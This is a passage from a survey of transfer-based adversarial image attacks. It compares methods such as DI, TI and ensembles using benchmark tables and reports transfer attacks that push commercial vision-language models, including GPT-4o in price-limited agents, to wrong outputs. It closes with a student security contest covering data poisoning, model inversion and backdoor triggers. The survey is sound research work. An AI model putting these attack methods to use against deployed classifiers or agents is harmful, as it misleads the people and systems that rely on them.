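|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.175 |
| MI | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 0.290 |
| NI | 87.2% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 0.300 |
| DI | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 0.176 |
| TI | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% | 0.178 |
| SI | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% | 0.187 |
| VT | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 0.200 |
| Admix | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% | 0.187 |

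DI led on every target. Its one-point lead over VT on the transformer could be chance, because repeated runs varied by up to 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues wrote that DI and TI always did best, but in this table VT beat TI on two of the three targets.

One study suggested that DI works well because it varies the input most. DI's transformation changed the surrogate model's score for its top label by 0.23, compared with 0.0017 for TI and 0.00039 for SI.

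MI and NI each used ten gradients (ten iterations with one copy), while the five attacks below them each used 250 (50 iterations with five copies). Giving MI more iterations would not have closed the gap, because its transfer peaked within ten and then tended to fall. DI was still improving after ten. The ten-step runs common in contests therefore favoured MI over DI.

### Gains that vanish against a stronger baseline

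In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether new attacks still helped once the older ones had been combined. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, includes more than 30 methods. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255, 100 iterations and 5,000 images that every target classified correctly. Ten networks each served as both surrogate and target, and 15 more served only as targets.

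The best combination used DI, TI, random noise, random removal of patches from the perturbation, and a variant of momentum. It cut the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%. Replacing the momentum variant with NI or MI made almost no difference, giving 42.45% and 42.46%. Adding SI weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 43.12%, and adding Admix left it at 44.11%.

Li and colleagues then added newer techniques to a plain iterative attack and to this combination. The three techniques in the table below disturb a classifier's internal responses, as the DLight entry did in CAAD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

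| Technique | Added to the plain attack | Added to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |
| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |

On the plain attack, NAA cut accuracy by 19 points. On the combination it had no benefit, and FIA made the attack much weaker.

Three other attacks, including VT, performed worse than simple baselines that used the same kinds of altered copies and the same number of gradients. Li and colleagues concluded that the gains probably came more from the averaging than from the mechanism each paper proposed.

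They also implemented TI by shifting the image, because that worked better than smoothing the gradient, TSAIL's cheap substitute.

### More than 100 attacks in 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses settings close to those of the 2017 contest, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations for non-targeted attacks. The attacks below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

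| Attack | Inception V3 | ViT | Swin | Guided denoiser | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| NI | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| SI | 52.1% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 17.7% |
| DI | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 19.9% |
| TI | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Patch-wise steps | 57.9% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| DEM | 91.0% | 48.2% | 71.4% | 74.8% | 35.6% |
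| OPS | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 98.1% | 88.9% |

The diverse inputs method (DI) still outperforms the Nesterov (NI) and scale-invariant (SI) methods. The diversity-ensemble method (DEM) is a version of DI that uses several copies of the image at different sizes in each step, much like Equation and LayneH's entry in Tianchi's ImageNet contest. Several later attacks that transform the image do not perform as well as DEM.

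OPS, which applies random operations to the surrogate and random changes to the image, far outperforms every older method. Newer attacks have therefore made real progress, but the benchmark fixed the number of iterations but not the number of gradients computed, so the table does not show how much of OPS's lead comes from extra computation.

TI looks much worse here than in the two 2023 studies, probably because the name covers two operations. Wang and colleagues smoothed the gradient on top of MI, while Li's group shifted the image. Zhao's group evidently shifted it too, since it counted TI's copies. In the 2026 table, smoothing reduced attack success on the transformer Swin but more than doubled it against DiffPure. This fits the earlier finding that smooth perturbations mainly help against defences that remove fine noise.

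Results for the same defence can also differ widely between benchmarks. A plain iterative attack on the guided denoiser succeeded on 5.9% of images in the 2026 study and 84.5% in Zhao's. The attack ran for ten steps in the 2026 study and 50 in Zhao's, and the two groups may have put the denoiser in front of different classifiers.

Targeted attacks still struggle. After 300 iterations, only OPS exceeded 0.3% against an adversarially trained network, and it reached 45.2%.

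### CAAD's defence winner under transfer attack

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 defences, including a feature-denoising network from CAAD's defence winners. The network mislabelled 18.6% of the unaltered photographs. With one exception, the attacks left its error rate between 18.2% and 22.6%.

The exception, RFA, raised the rate to 53.4% by using an adversarially trained surrogate. The CAAD attack winners had also used one for their targeted entry in 2018. The network therefore resists most transfer attacks well, but an attacker who expects an adversarially trained target can choose a surrogate to suit it.

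### Comparing attacks at equal image quality

Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in visibility. In the first table, measured by LPIPS, MI and NI change the image much more than PGD does, while DI and TI change it hardly more. DI does worse on another measure, FID, scoring 66.1 against 47.6 for MI and 33.8 for PGD.

Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images. The students gave the worst ratings to images made by trained networks, which are related to the transformation networks that did well in CAAD's non-targeted track. But four of the five trained-network attacks transferred better to Google Cloud Vision than any attack of another kind. The best changed the service's top label on 94 of 100 images, compared with 65 for DI and 55 for PGD.

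The trained networks' advantage depends on the perturbation budget and the attack they are compared with. At 8/255, Li and colleagues found that the best trained network reduced the targets' accuracy to 52.91%, while the combination of older methods reduced it to 31.14%. The USTC entrants had similarly found in 2018 that their networks did badly at small budgets.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses a fairer test, comparing images on eight measures of quality at a fixed success rate. Stronger attacks tended to produce better images than weaker ones at the same success rate, because they could use a smaller perturbation budget. This weakens the argument that transfer and image quality necessarily conflict.

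The winners of a 2025 contest with 13 teams compared their attack with a traditional one on success rate and similarity to the original image. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports that their attack succeeded 100% of the time when transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a structural similarity of 0.78. At nearly the same similarity, the traditional attack succeeded 15.35% of the time. Comparing success rates at similar similarity is the right approach, though this test covers only one pair of models.

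Fazlija and colleagues asked human raters to judge images made with a version of the 2021 unrestricted winners' attack. The raters found them about as modified as images from the least noticeable of the six white-box attacks in the main study.

### Ensembles and transformers

Attacking several surrogates together remains one of the most effective contest methods. In the 2026 benchmark, MI on ResNet-50 alone fooled ViT on 14.5% of images and Swin on 28.1%. Using a plain ensemble of four convolutional networks raised these rates to 32.2% and 65.3%, but required four times as many gradient computations.

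Wang and colleagues' averages over 13 models do not support their conclusion that equal weights are "suboptimal" and that four newer schemes beat them. The plain ensemble scored 66.8%, one of the newer schemes 67.1%, and the other three between 59.7% and 66.2%. A method that samples many versions of its surrogates scored 74.1%.

A transformer can also be the better surrogate. When Li and colleagues used one attack on top of their combination, adversarial examples made on ViT-B reduced the other models' average accuracy to 28.80%, compared with 31.97% for examples made on ResNet-50. The gap was wider for the hardest target, which kept 37.24% accuracy against the ViT-B examples and 48.32% against the ResNet-50 examples.

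Random cropping gives weaker results in targeted attacks. One method in the 2026 benchmark attacks the whole image and a random crop together, and pushes the surrogate model to respond the same way to both. It produced the chosen label on every image for ResNet-50, but on only 0.9% of images for ViT and 4.3% for Swin.

### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Many use an image encoder related to CLIP, a public network that matches pictures with text, so an attacker can use public models as surrogates for a commercial one.

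*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of agents meant to stay within a price limit, reports attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o that used surrogate models. Two surrogates used separately gave success rates of 13% and 16%. Using them together raised the rate to 41%, and adding two more raised it to 45%.

The shared encoder seems to explain part of this. In the same study, an attack succeeded on 82% of images against a CLIP encoder, but on 45% and 39% against two encoders outside the CLIP family. The figures are rounded and the tests are preliminary.

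DI has also become part of the standard method for attacking commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for example, adds both DI and an ensemble to every attack it compares when the target is a commercial model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, because plain transfer works less well on those models.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a higher success rate in its title, above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That figure and the 45% come from different tasks, so they can't be compared to measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

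### Did the contests narrow the research?

Later critics object that many papers still use ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and about ten attack steps. These choices closely match the contest rules, although the critics do not blame the contests for them.

Li and colleagues found that tests confined to ResNet and Inception networks led to different conclusions about which attack was best. Many earlier papers had also fed altered images into target models without the models' usual resizing and cropping. Restoring those steps raised the target models' accuracy under a plain attack from 86.16% to 87.79%.

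*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that a large perturbation budget can make attacks look more transferable than they are, because the visible damage alone may confuse any model. Its main test uses a budget of 4/255 for non-targeted attacks. Most targeted attacks almost never succeed at that budget, so the paper also tests them at 16/255.

Contestants also knew that the target models were trained on ImageNet. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the common way of testing transfer attacks gives attackers prior knowledge that a true black-box attacker would lack.

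The contests in China varied more than the research that followed. CAAD used a perturbation budget of 32, Alibaba's contest used product photographs and scored the size of each change, and the 2021 white-box track already used 4/255 on ImageNet. ImageNet was the usual test set for image classifiers before any of these contests, and researchers could download many networks trained on it.

The main contest methods also worked in other settings. DI and TI are part of the best combination in TA-Bench at half the usual budget and across very different networks. TI also helped when Dong and colleagues limited the sum of the squared changes rather than the largest change, which the contests limited. Its smoothing raised the momentum attack's success against all eight defences with each of four surrogates, though never above 36%.

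Shared settings let later researchers rerun old attacks and find gains that did not hold up. Narrow comparisons probably did the most harm to the claims made for newer attacks, which researchers often tested against only the weakest form of a single older method.

### Security contests in 2026

Some Chinese AI security contests no longer involve altered photographs. *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), the guide to a contest for university students, sets three tasks for a final on 22 August 2026:

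- **Poisoned data.** The platform corrupts a random share of a training set, for example 10%, and teams write a program to find the corrupted items.
- **Model inversion.** The platform queries a model and tries to reconstruct its training data, and teams try to prevent this, for instance by adding noise.
- **Watermarks.** The platform trains a model to leave a hidden mark in its output, and teams write a program to detect the mark.

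The guide also describes backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model fail when they appear. One example is a mark painted on a pylon that makes an inspection drone try to land there. The final has no separate task for backdoors.

In the student contest, unlike in CAAD, the platform supplies the attack in the first two tasks and the watermark in the third, so the teams never face one another's methods. This difference is important, but one contest is not evidence of what every host now tests.
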